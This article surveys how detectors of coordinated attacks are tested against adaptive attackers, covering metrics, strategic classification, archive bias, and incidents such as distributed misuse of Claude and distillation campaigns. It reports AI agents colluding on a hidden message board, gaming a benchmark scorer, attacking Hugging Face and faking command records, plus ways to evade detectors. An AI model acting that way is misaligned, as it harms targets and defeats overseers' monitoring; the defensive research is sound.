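# Testing detectors of coordinated attacks against attackers who adapt

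## Detectors of coordinated behaviour and how they are tested

A group-level detector is a classifier that combines evidence from several accounts or AI agents to decide whether they are working together to cause harm. Much of the published work is on detecting influence operations on social media. Newer detectors look for people who spread their misuse of a language model over many accounts so that no single account looks bad. A campaign is one coordinated attack, including the actions of every account or agent that serves its goal. Evaluators usually test group-level detectors on a fixed collection of campaigns, but real attackers can study a detector and change what they do.

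In an invented example, one person who wants to break into a company's network uses six accounts on the same AI coding assistant in one afternoon. One account asks for a list of the company's public servers, another asks what an error message means, and the other four make similarly routine requests. A per-account classifier gives each account a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.7. The six accounts score 0.30, 0.35, 0.25, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.35, so all of them pass. A group-level detector links the accounts because their requests concern the same servers. It adds their scores to get 1.95 and flags the group because the total exceeds its threshold of 1.5 for six accounts.

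Linking accounts is harder than adding up their scores. On a busy service, thousands of innocent accounts might score 0.3 on a given day, and any six of them would also add up to 1.8. Suppose that 5% of ordinary accounts score 0.25 or more. If six ordinary accounts shared a target and their scores were independent, the probability that all six reached 0.25 would be 0.05⁶, or about 1.6 in a hundred million. But accounts that share a target are often alike for ordinary reasons. For example, a company's six identical maintenance agents would touch the same servers and get similar scores. Correlated activity with an innocent cause is called legitimate coordination. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied attackers who copy a language model by querying it from many accounts, and concluded that a monitor can spot such an attack only when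 the attacking accounts, taken together, look more unusual than any group of innocent users active that week.

### From single actions to a flagged group

Two very different detectors illustrate the usual steps. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) presents a general method for finding coordinated accounts on a platform such as Twitter. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor for live requests to AI agents.

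The monitor of Brown and colleagues first uses a language model to rate how suspicious each request is, from 0 to 1. The social media method does not score individual actions, and a single repost would show hardly any sign of harm anyway. Pacheco and colleagues instead record traces of behaviour, which may be content (hashtags, links, images), activity (times and places) or identity (names, profile pictures). They point out that an account that changes its handle may be normal, but a group of accounts that rotate handles among themselves is unlikely to be a coincidence.

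The next step is to link accounts. Pacheco and colleagues connect each account to the things it posted, then connect two accounts directly if their lists overlap to a surprising degree. In some of their case studies, rare posts carry more weight than widely shared ones. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) notes that the two accounts need never have interacted. Brown and colleagues link by meaning, turning each agent's conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. If *e* is the embedding of the new request and *c*ⱼ the centre of cluster *j*, the monitor computes the inner product *e*·*c*ⱼ for every cluster and takes the largest. If the largest is below a set value, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest cluster and shifts its centre a little. The monitor uses cluster centres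 because comparing each request with every earlier conversation would be too slow for live traffic. A provider can also link accounts by the tools they use, or by infrastructure such as network addresses, payment details and devices. Khilar observes that providers try infrastructure first and that a determined attacker can remove these traces.

The trace a designer picks strongly affects how many of an operation's accounts a detector can find. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) built five networks of similar accounts from influence operations that Twitter had exposed, one network per trace. The network based on rapid reposting contained 71% of the operation's accounts for Cuba and 11% for Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. The network based on shared links contained 44% for Cuba and 89% for Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. All five together contained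 97% and 96%, respectively. No later step can detect an account that is missing from the network, so these percentages are upper limits on the share of accounts each trace could find.

After linking, the detector pools the evidence and compares it with a threshold. The monitor of Brown and colleagues stores each cluster's suspicious conversations, without duplicates and sorted by score. It adds the *k* highest scores and compares the sum with a threshold that the researchers set on separate data. It also requires *k* earlier conversations above a minimum score, so that one alarming conversation can't get a whole cluster flagged. Luceri and colleagues found that weak links are worth pooling too. Earlier methods kept pairs of accounts that strongly resembled each other. When Luceri and colleagues instead kept accounts that resembled many others, the share of flagged accounts that belonged to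 an operation rose by 0.42 on average, and the detector still found about as many of the operation's accounts.

The last step is to review the suspicious clusters, because similarity does not prove harm. Brown and colleagues pass the few suspicious clusters to a second language model, which reads the conversations side by side and allows or refuses the request. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person inspect the groups. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) distinguishes coordinated behaviour, meaning exceptional similarity between users whether or not they are genuine, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, Meta's term for operations that depend on fake accounts. For example, a hashtag campaign by a real social movement is coordinated but not inauthentic.

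This design has two general weaknesses. The first is that somebody has to see all the accounts. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect attackers who use AI agents to spread their steps over several models, vendors and platforms, which would leave no single observer with enough data to pool. The second is that the design depends on the accounts behaving alike. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, write that detection of coordinated accounts generally relies on activity too similar to be independent, and that agents run by language models can reduce the similarity by varying their slang and posting rhythm. They argue from what the technology permits and report no test of a detector. However, when Brown and colleagues had people attack their monitor, the attackers kept reusing variants of the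 same attack even after switching accounts, and the monitor flagged them more often as the variants accumulated. Perhaps an attacker can vary how the accounts write and post more easily than the task they share.

### Two kinds of adversary

In the invented case, a single operator uses all six accounts to carry out a plan. If an account is lost, the operator only has to replace it. Nearly all the detectors above assume this kind of adversary.

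AI agents can also start coordinating without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to organise an attack on the company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a more controlled setting, *Colosseum* (2026) gave language-model agents a joint task and a secret channel between some of them, and most of the models tested tended to collude.

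When the agents all belong to one company, shared infrastructure is almost no evidence of collusion, because innocent and colluding agents alike run on that company's machines, often with the same underlying model. The evidence has to come from the agents' messages to each other and their actions, which can conflict. *Colosseum* reports "collusion on paper", where agents plan in their messages to collude but then often choose actions that aren't collusive. An evaluator has to decide beforehand whether such a group counts as a campaign, because the answer determines whether a detector that reads only messages or one that reads only actions is marked correct.

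### What the scores measure

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of campaigns (or of malicious accounts, where stated) that the detector catches | 40 of 50 campaigns: 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of innocent accounts, conversations or groups that the detector flags | 200 of 10,000 innocent conversations: 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are really malicious | 80 of 100 flagged accounts: 0.80 |
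| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR*/(*P*+*R*) | *P* = 0.80 and *R* = 0.50: 0.62 |
| AUC (area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate) | Chance that a random malicious item scores higher than a random innocent one; guessing gives 0.5 | Right order in 90 of 100 pairs: 0.90 |
| Time to detection | Attacker steps, or time, before the first correct flag | First flag on step 13: 12 steps |

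To interpret any of these numbers, a reader first needs to know what was counted, such as accounts or campaigns. In a test with one campaign of 1,000 accounts and nine campaigns of 10 accounts each, a detector that flags every account in the large campaign and none in the others would have a recall of 92% by account and 10% by campaign. A detector that flags exactly one account in each campaign would have a recall of 100% by campaign and under 1% by account.

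Real results can be nearly as lopsided. Khilar hid 50 attacking accounts among the users in real chat logs, each sending no more queries than a typical user. On a campaign of computer-generated maths questions, the group test caught the attack in 93% of weeks and the per-account monitors in at most 1%. When the group test fired, 94 to 100% of the accounts it flagged were attackers, but they were only 12 to 31% of all the attackers, so a provider that closed only those accounts would leave most of the campaign running. This was also one of the easier campaigns to catch. On one with a broader mix of generated prompts, the same test caught 1%. The attackers also made up a far larger share of the accounts than they would on a real service.

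Studies differ in what they count as catching a campaign. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests. With 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, their group-level monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns while refusing 1.47% of innocent conversations. The best per-account monitor caught 55% while refusing the same share of innocent conversations. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) uses a stricter measure, which lowers a detector's score if it splits one campaign across several flagged groups, because an analyst then has to piece the campaign together by hand.

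False-positive rates also depend on the unit being counted. If a monitor wrongly refuses 2% of innocent conversations and its errors are independent, a person who holds fifty conversations a month has a 64% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. The unit also affects how much can be concluded from a test with no false alarms. One of the tests in Khilar's study gave none in 960 samples of innocent traffic. The samples came from only 24 weeks, and accounts in the same week share news and homework deadlines, so the result puts the true rate below about 12%. If the 960 samples had been independent, the bound would have been about 0.3%.

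AUC summarises a detector's performance over every possible threshold, including many that no provider would use. Khilar compared two detectors on the maths campaign, one with an AUC of 0.97 and the other with 0.88. When both were set to a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector with the lower AUC caught more, 80% against 70%. The problem with F1 is that it changes with the share of innocent accounts in the test, even when the detector stays the same.

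Time to detection must also account for campaigns that the detector never catches. Brown and colleagues score each missed campaign at its full length, so an undetected 40-step attack counts as 40. Leaving out missed campaigns would overrate a detector that catches a few easy ones early. Recall can't replace time to detection, because it counts a flag on the last step as a catch even though a flag that late prevents very little.

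### Fixed tests, adaptive attackers and red teams

A static test set is a collection of campaigns fixed before the evaluation, so it does not change in response to the detector. Test sets for influence operations often use data from Twitter, which released over 141 datasets from 21 countries. Luceri and colleagues used operations from six countries and ordinary users who posted the same hashtags in the same period. Their labels rely on Twitter's judgement of who took part, and Twitter has not disclosed how it made that judgement.

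Detectors are normally tested on static datasets, with good reason. Once the campaigns have been collected and labelled, another run takes little more than computing time, other laboratories can repeat it, and detectors can be compared on the same data. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), for example, compares its detector with three earlier ones on the same datasets. Even with shared data, the evaluation protocol can cause problems. That study holds out one account at a time and trains on all the others, which can leave the held-out account's partners in the training data. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) reports better agreement with the labels than earlier work, but acknowledges that the two evaluation protocols can't be made exactly equivalent.

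An adaptive attacker changes strategy using knowledge of the detector or feedback from it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, note that no operator in the archived data is trying to avoid the detectors that researchers train on that data.

A red team, a group of people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, can supply the missing attacker. Brown and colleagues gave six people two months and let them see the monitor's scores and clusters as they worked. Such limits make up the attacker budget, which covers the accounts, time, queries, computing and skill that an attacker may use in a test. Afterwards, the team sorted its attacks into four strategy families. Attacks in the same family avoid detection in the same way, even if their details differ.

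Tian and Rizoiu used software in place of people. A simulated operator and a detector take turns learning against each other, which is called co-evolution. A detector trained this way may have learned to beat only that operator, so the evaluator can freeze the detector and test it against a new adaptive attacker, which is called a re-attack. All these methods take more resources than running a detector on an archive, and their results are somewhat less comparable, since two red teams with the same budget may well find different weaknesses.

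## What a score on fixed campaigns is meant to predict

Someone who reads that a detector caught 90% of the campaigns in a static test set usually wants to know what share of next year's campaigns it will catch. The test does not measure that. To see how much the two rates can differ, let *a* be an attacker's strategy for running a campaign, which covers how many accounts take part, how they divide the work, what they post or request, and when. Let *r*(*a*, *D*) be the chance that detector *D* catches a campaign that uses strategy *a*. *D* includes the detector's threshold, because any detector can catch every campaign by flagging everybody.

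### Three kinds of recall

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Test recall | Average of *r*(*a*, *D*) over the campaigns in the test set |
| Deployed recall | Average of *r*(*a*, *D*) over *Q*(*D*), the mix of strategies that attackers use once *D* is in operation |
| Worst-case recall | Minimum of *r*(*a*, *D*) over *S*(*B*), the strategies that an attacker with budget *B* can find and that still reach the goal |

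The provider cares about deployed recall, which nobody can measure in advance. *Q*(*D*) depends on *D* because attackers may choose their strategies with the detector in mind.

The worst case should include only attacks that can achieve the attacker's goal within a budget *B*. Six accounts that ask only innocent questions will escape any sensible detector, but they won't break into a company's network. Without a budget, the attacker could hire a thousand strangers to send one request each. If *B* is at least as large as the budget of every attacker who turns up, deployed recall can't be lower than worst-case recall. An evaluator can rarely compute the worst case exactly. A successful attack proves that worst-case recall is low, but an evaluator who finds no such attack may have missed one.

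### Why test recall and deployed recall differ

Averaging *r* over each of five collections of campaigns splits the gap between test recall and deployed recall into four parts. The collections are the campaigns in the test set, all those that the same sources could have supplied, all those that ran in the same period whether or not anyone noticed them, all those that would run next year without *D*, and all those that will run next year with *D* in use. Each part is the difference between one average and the next, and the four parts add up exactly to the gap.

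A detector's recall on the test set can differ from its recall on other campaigns from the same sources because of sampling error. If it catches 45 of 50 independent campaigns, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on campaigns from those sources is about 79% to 96%. If it catches 4,500 of 5,000, the interval narrows to about 89% to 91%. Both intervals assume that nobody tuned the detector on the test campaigns, because tuning would inflate the score.

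Selection bias also affects the score, because an archive holds only campaigns that somebody noticed. Suppose half of all real campaigns are clumsy and half are careful, and *D* catches 95% of the clumsy ones and 40% of the careful ones. Its true recall is then about 0.68. If clumsy campaigns make up 90% of the archive, its measured recall will be about 0.90.

Drift covers new actors and new periods, which are changes that would have happened without *D*. It can be large. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about in July 2022. They went through 4,600 pages to find 100 that might have been attempts to fool the detector. The others were unlike its training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. They concluded that most of this detector's failures came from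 "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted.

The last step is the attackers' response to *D* itself, which outsiders can't easily distinguish from drift. *CrawlPhish*, a study of 112,005 phishing websites over 14 months in 2018 and 2019, found that the share using code in the visitor's browser to hide their content from automated checks grew from 23.32% to 33.70%. These tricks exist to defeat detection, so part of the growth was probably a response. But the totals would look the same if existing attackers had changed nothing and new ones had arrived with better tools.

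Testing on more campaigns of the same kind reduces only the sampling error. A hundred times as many operations from the same archive would still include only those that somebody noticed, from the same years, run by people who had never encountered *D*. A larger test can even mislead, because readers may take an interval of 89% to 91% as a precise forecast for next year when it is precise only about the archive.

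### A worked example

Suppose the test set for a detector of influence operations contains three strategy families. Later a fourth family appears, in which the accounts share a theme but no links, wording or timing.

| Strategy family | Detector catches | Share of test set | Share after attackers shift | Share after a new family appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts post at the same moment | 97% | 70% | 20% | 14% |
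| Accounts share the same links | 85% | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Accounts take turns over several weeks | 50% | 10% | 60% | 42% |
| Accounts share only a theme | 20% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Overall recall | | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

In the test set, recall is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 0.90. After the shift it is 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.50, or 0.66. The detector is the same, and attackers have only moved towards a method that was already in the test set. When the new family makes up 30% of campaigns, recall falls further, to 0.52.

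If an evaluator publishes recall for each family, readers can redo this sum with their own guess about the future mix. As long as attackers use only the three original families, recall cannot fall below 0.50, the rate for the hardest one. That limit no longer holds if attackers use a family missing from the test. If every attacker adopted the new method, recall would be 0.20, and readers could not have predicted this from the original results.

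The shift can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. A rival detector that catches 80% of each original family scores 0.80 on the test set, so a buyer who relies on the test would reject it. After the shift it still scores 0.80, well above the first detector's 0.66.

Re-weighting makes the recall estimate less precise because it gives more weight to the family with the fewest tests. A set of 100 campaigns would include only ten in which accounts take turns. If the detector catches five of them, the 95% interval for its detection rate on that family runs from about 24% to 76%. Recall after the shift could then be from about 0.51 to 0.82, even if the other two rates are exactly right.

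However, recall can fall even when fewer campaigns succeed. Suppose that every attacker whose accounts post at the same moment gives up, and nobody else changes. Out of every 100 original campaigns, 30 remain and the detector catches 22, so recall drops from 0.90 to 0.73. But only 8 campaigns now succeed, down from about 10. A provider should therefore track both the number of successful campaigns and the share it catches, as far as it can estimate them.

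### Theories of data that respond to a classifier

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the attackers' response as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier *f*, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. Contestant holds an input *x* and may change it to another input *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), choosing the *y* that maximizes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Since acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, Contestant changes a rejected input only if an accepted one is available at a cost below 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that the classifier's decision after any change matches the true label of the original input. The strategic maximum is the highest payoff any classifier can achieve against a Contestant who responds this way.

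Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits pupils based on the number of books in their parents' home, because that number is correlated with success at school. Suppose the school wants families that started with at least 100 books, and families can buy more at an invented price of 0.04 each on the game's scale. They will buy up to 49 books, for 1.96, but not 50. So the school sets its bar at 149, which a family with 100 books can reach by buying 49, while a family with 99 would need 50. Families that start with 100 to 148 books still buy more to get in, but the school admits only the families it wanted.

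The provider of an AI service has less room to tighten its attack detector's threshold to allow for disguise. The deserving families in the example buy books too, but innocent users don't know they should look less suspicious, so a tighter threshold flags more of them.

Contestant knows *f* in this game, but real attackers usually have to guess it. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust defence, because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from a classifier's decisions. Partial knowledge also makes attackers' behaviour harder to predict. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines a Jury that hides its classifier but plans as if Contestant knew it. Small differences between the real classifier and Contestant's estimate can make Jury's plan fail completely. To forecast deployed recall, an evaluator therefore needs some idea of what attackers believe about the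 detector, because a forecast that assumes they know how it really works may be inaccurate.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use a more general framework with no cost function. A model has parameters θ, and putting it to use produces data with a distribution that depends on θ, written here as *P*(θ). If ℓ(*Z*; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a data point *Z*, its performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

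PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) over *Z* drawn from *P*(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A stable detector may still catch few campaigns, even when a different detector would have pushed attackers towards strategies that are easier to catch.

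Providers often respond to changing attacks by retraining, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under certain conditions. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), and the data must not change too much in response to the model. They call the data ε-sensitive if the earth mover's distance between *P*(θ) and *P*(θ′), the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

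In the same notation, a static test measures the average loss of a new detector θ on *P*(θ₀), because the archived campaigns ran while some older detector θ₀ was in use. In deployment, the detector's average loss is taken over *P*(θ) instead. If the loss changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the data, the two averages differ by at most *L* × ε × ‖θ − θ₀‖. A static test should therefore predict deployment loss best for a small update to a detector that attackers have already faced, and worst for a new kind of detector.

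That bound suits a suspicion score better than it suits recall, because a tiny change in the data can move a campaign across the threshold. Attackers may also change their behavior abruptly. If a hundred attackers rent the same software and its maker changes one setting, all of them change at once. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out that performative prediction assumes a smooth response, whereas other models describe what people want. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, so their theory covers the response to a detector but not drift.

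### How strong an attacker to assume

Some security researchers hold that only a defence's worst-case performance matters. This view comes largely from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. It examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and its new attacks got round seven of them. Testing for the worst case also means that the evaluator doesn't have to guess who will attack. A provider that has tested its detector only against typical attackers doesn't know how it will perform against an unusual one, and a method that one skilled person discovers can soon be for sale to everyone else.

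Apruzzese and colleagues argue that this research has moved away from what attackers do. The field's standard method uses gradients, which show how to change an input to move the classifier's output fastest. In their 100 suspicious phishing pages, they found blurred logos (23 pages), cropped images (20) and missing company names (16), among other tricks phishers had used for decades. They reason that a criminal weighs costs against benefits and will use the cheap method if it works. They also quote a July 2022 Twitter discussion in which the head of AI at the security company Sophos wrote that the expensive part is building a tool that can "create a diverse set of attacks with no obvious watermarks".

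Their evidence is suggestive rather than strong. The 100 pages came from a queue of cases the detector was unsure about, so a page that fooled it completely would not have been there. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, still cites them for the lack of any concrete case. This suggests that none has surfaced, but it adds no new search. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compared research with the answers of 271 practitioners. It concluded that researchers often assume attackers have information that is rarely available in practice, although every type of attack it considered could apply somewhere.

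Evidence also suggests that attackers are becoming more skilled. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and that recipients then reported. They describe sophisticated evasion as increasingly common. Their sample contains only messages that got through, so it can't show what share of all phishing is this sophisticated.

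Even if real attackers are as unsophisticated as Apruzzese and colleagues believe, a static score may still overstate how well a detector will do against them. They also describe a 2021 competition in which people had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would pass them. None of the attackers could see inside the detectors, but four teams succeeded on every page with every detector, so recall on those altered pages was zero. The winning team, which used the fewest queries to the detectors (320), had two people, took 42 days and relied on knowledge of web pages. A single person who used 608 queries finished in 12 days.

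In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) calculated how little effort it can take to evade a phishing detector. They trained four types of classifier on a public set of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features. Every classifier had an AUC of at least 0.979 on held-out sites. They then scored the effort of each change an attacker could make, counting a change that takes less than a day as 1, and searched for the set of changes with the lowest total that would get a detected site through. The median total was 2 for all four classifiers. For each classifier, three features accounted for about 80 to 96% of the changes.

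A better classifier can't fix this. Allagan and colleagues show that if half the detected sites can escape with a single change that takes the least possible effort, then the median effort needed for evasion is that minimum, whatever the classifier. Only using different features or making the changes harder can raise it. Their effort figures are estimates, and their search always finds the easiest route, which a real attacker with limited feedback might not. Still, almost anyone could put in two days' work, so the attacker's sophistication hardly matters.

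Much of the dispute goes away once worst-case recall is reported for a stated amount of attacker effort. In the worked example, suppose that an attacker needs a week of work to learn to take turns over several weeks, and three months to learn the method with only a shared theme. Worst-case recall is then 0.50 for an attacker with a month to work and 0.20 for one with half a year. Someone who expects mostly low-effort attackers can plan around the first figure, and someone who fears attacks by a government can use the second. The effort required will change, however. Sophos's remark about the effort needed for variety dates from 2022, and language models have since made it much easier to produce many different texts. Schroeder and colleagues expect influence operations to use language models in this way.

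### When a fixed test does predict

A static score can be a good guide if changing strategy is costly. In strategic classification, an attacker keeps using a method that the detector catches if every safer method costs more than escaping is worth. A gang that has paid for thousands of accounts with years of history, and can't replace them quickly, may go on using them in much the same way. But every route of escape has to be costly. Allagan and colleagues tested a set of eight features that leaned towards those that are slow and expensive to change, such as the age of a domain, and assumed that attackers could not fully repair the slow ones. With the more complex classifiers, 17 to 19% of the detected sites had no way to escape within the budget. For the rest, the median cost of escape was still 2, because the set also included the site's security certificate, which an attacker can change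 in a day.

The score can also stay valid when attackers adapt if the detector relies on something the attackers need to achieve their goal. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network and set the costs to reflect this. A spammer can remove a link to malware, but the message then no longer serves its purpose. Apruzzese and colleagues report the same idea from Facebook, where one layer of the defences relies on spammers having to behave differently from normal users to reach many people.

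How well a group-level detector's score predicts its performance against attackers who adapt depends on what the accounts have to share. People who want to break into one company's network have to deal with that company's servers, however they write their requests, but they can send those requests at different times. The same distinction may explain why Khilar's group test caught model copiers who asked maths questions far more often than those who sent a broad mix of prompts. An attacker who wants only the model's skill at maths has to ask about maths, so the high recall may last. The score on maths questions predicts very little about attackers who want a general copy, because they can ask about anything.

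Both conditions limit only how attackers respond to the detector. Even if attackers can't practically change the features it uses, its score may still come from too few campaigns, from only the clumsier half of campaigns, or from a year when different people were attacking.

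## Choosing test campaigns from archives, incidents and simulations

An evaluator can draw test campaigns from archives of accounts that platforms have removed, from reports of particular incidents, or from a simulation. Archives contain only what somebody caught. Incident reports are few, and the defender usually writes them. Simulated campaigns reflect their designer's assumptions about how attackers behave. These weaknesses only partly overlap, so it usually helps to use all three sources, as long as the evaluator records where each campaign came from.

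### What archives leave out

The selection bias in an archive of removed accounts is a form of survivorship bias, because the archive contains only campaigns that the platform detected. If a strategy makes up a share *p* of all campaigns and the platform catches a share *c* of the campaigns that use it, the strategy's share of the archive is proportional to *p* × *c*.

In the earlier example of clumsy and careful campaigns, the clumsy ones made up half of all campaigns but 90% of the archive. That would happen if the platform caught 45% of the clumsy ones and 5% of the careful ones. An evaluator who knew both catch rates could correct for this by counting each archived careful campaign as 20 and each clumsy one as about 2.2. But nobody knows the rates, because the number of campaigns the platform missed is unknown. And if the platform never catches a strategy, the archive has no example of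 it to re-weight.

An archive also favours detectors that resemble the one that built it. If a platform finds campaigns by looking for shared links, nearly all its archived campaigns will have shared links, and a new detector that looks for them will score well. A detector that uses a different clue gets no credit for the campaigns it alone would have caught, since they aren't in the archive. Correct detections can even lower its score. If the platform removed 80 of a campaign's 100 accounts and the new detector finds the other 20, the test will count those 20 as false positives because they aren't labelled as part of the campaign.

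Some platforms have no archive. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) point out in *TeleTwin* that the messaging service Telegram moderates little and publishes no data on removals. Simulations can share the limits of archives. The simulated operator that Tian and Rizoiu train, for instance, starts by imitating archived operations.

The best check on survivorship bias is a set of campaigns that the platform didn't find itself, perhaps ones exposed by a leak, a court case or a tip from another company. If a detector catches 90% of the campaigns the platform found and 60% of those outsiders exposed, results from the archive probably overstate how well it works. This check still leaves out campaigns that nobody noticed.

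### Three incidents

In a February 2026 post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accuses three AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its model Claude through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. The three campaigns looked different. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of varied types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation.

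According to the post, the companies bought access through resellers, who replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. An earlier test set might well have lacked such mixed traffic, because evaluators usually label each account as either malicious or innocent. A reseller's account can be both, and could also serve two campaigns at once. Khilar's tests used 50 attacking accounts that did nothing but attack.

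MiniMax's campaign also included a change that a fixed recording could easily lack. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A detector that links accounts by what they ask for might have split the campaign in two at that point. As far as the post indicates, MiniMax was responding to the product launch and not to a detector.

All these figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and argues in its post for export controls on chips. Anthropic attributes the campaigns "with high confidence" from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation by other companies. It doesn't give a false-positive rate for the methods it used to find the accounts.

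Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and named GTG-1002. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Their software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, peaking at several operations per second.

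A test set from early 2025 might have included harmful tasks split into a few requests, but probably not a campaign whose plan existed only outside the conversations. In GTG-1002 the attackers' own software kept track of progress and combined the results, so Claude received individual tasks without the wider malicious context. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. The report credits the eventual detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", which suggests a test using only a short extract would have missed the most useful clue.

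This account also comes from the defender, Anthropic, which acknowledges that it can see only how the attackers used Claude. It calls them a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, more cautiously lists the campaign under a "likely China nexus" actor, but its entry is not a second observation of the attack.

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, AI agents coordinated without a human operator directing them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible. According to a reconstruction by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one agent set up the main message board on 8 July inside a shared store of software packages. More than 50 agents joined within hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part. They mostly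 looked for ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked.

Earlier test sets might have lacked a campaign that acquires its members and target while under way. A detector that flags all 1,200 agents has a precision of 100% if the evaluator labels them all as malicious, but 58% if only the 700 attackers count. The choice of labels also affects time to detection, since the board was running for about two and a half days before the attack began. METR found that the agents had also faked records of commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, mostly as small tests of the technique, so a detector that relied on the transcripts would sometimes have used false information.

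Of the three reports, this one comes closest to being independent. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. But OpenAI chose the period they could study and could redact non-public information, although METR states that no undisclosed redaction mattered to its conclusions. The period excluded the unsanctioned message boards that OpenAI's agents had used in training since May, so a test campaign based on the report would miss that earlier activity. The investigators also had AI agents do much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

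Reports of this kind are becoming more common. Malpedia, an online index of threat research, lists more than 30 labelled actors under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. The index doesn't show how many of those actors used several accounts together.

### Two synthetic collections and their realism checks

In a synthetic campaign, the evaluator knows exactly which accounts took part, which is almost never true of real data. The drawback is that somebody had to decide how the attackers behave. Two collections from October 2026 include different tests of their own realism, and both tests showed limits in that realism.

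*TeleTwin* simulates how Telegram channels discussed the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels between March and August 2025. They used the messages from March to May to build simulated versions of 100 channels. Each simulated channel is a language model given the real channel's description, eight of its posts and its usual posting rhythm. They then compared the simulation with what the same channels posted from June to August, a period that included the war between Iran and Israel.

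The simulated channels, which were given no warning of the war, reacted to replayed messages from 20 state-affiliated channels. Their daily number of messages about the conflict correlated with the real series at 0.86, against 0.64 for a simple statistical model that posts more whenever official sources do. But on the first day of the war, the real volume rose to 10.6 times its recent level, while the simulated volume only about doubled. A classifier could also tell simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

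Antonakaki and Ioannidis then added invented campaigns both to the real messages and to the simulation. Among the real messages, a detector that compares posts by meaning had an AUC of 1.00 on every campaign in which each channel pushed its story four times a day. In the simulation, the same detector scored only about 0.6 on a campaign of reworded posts, not much better than guessing. The innocent simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones did, so the campaign didn't stand out. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts in the simulation, which explains some of the drop. A simulation can evidently get the daily rhythm right and still be useless for testing a detector that relies on similarity, so the realism check has to cover whatever the detector measures.

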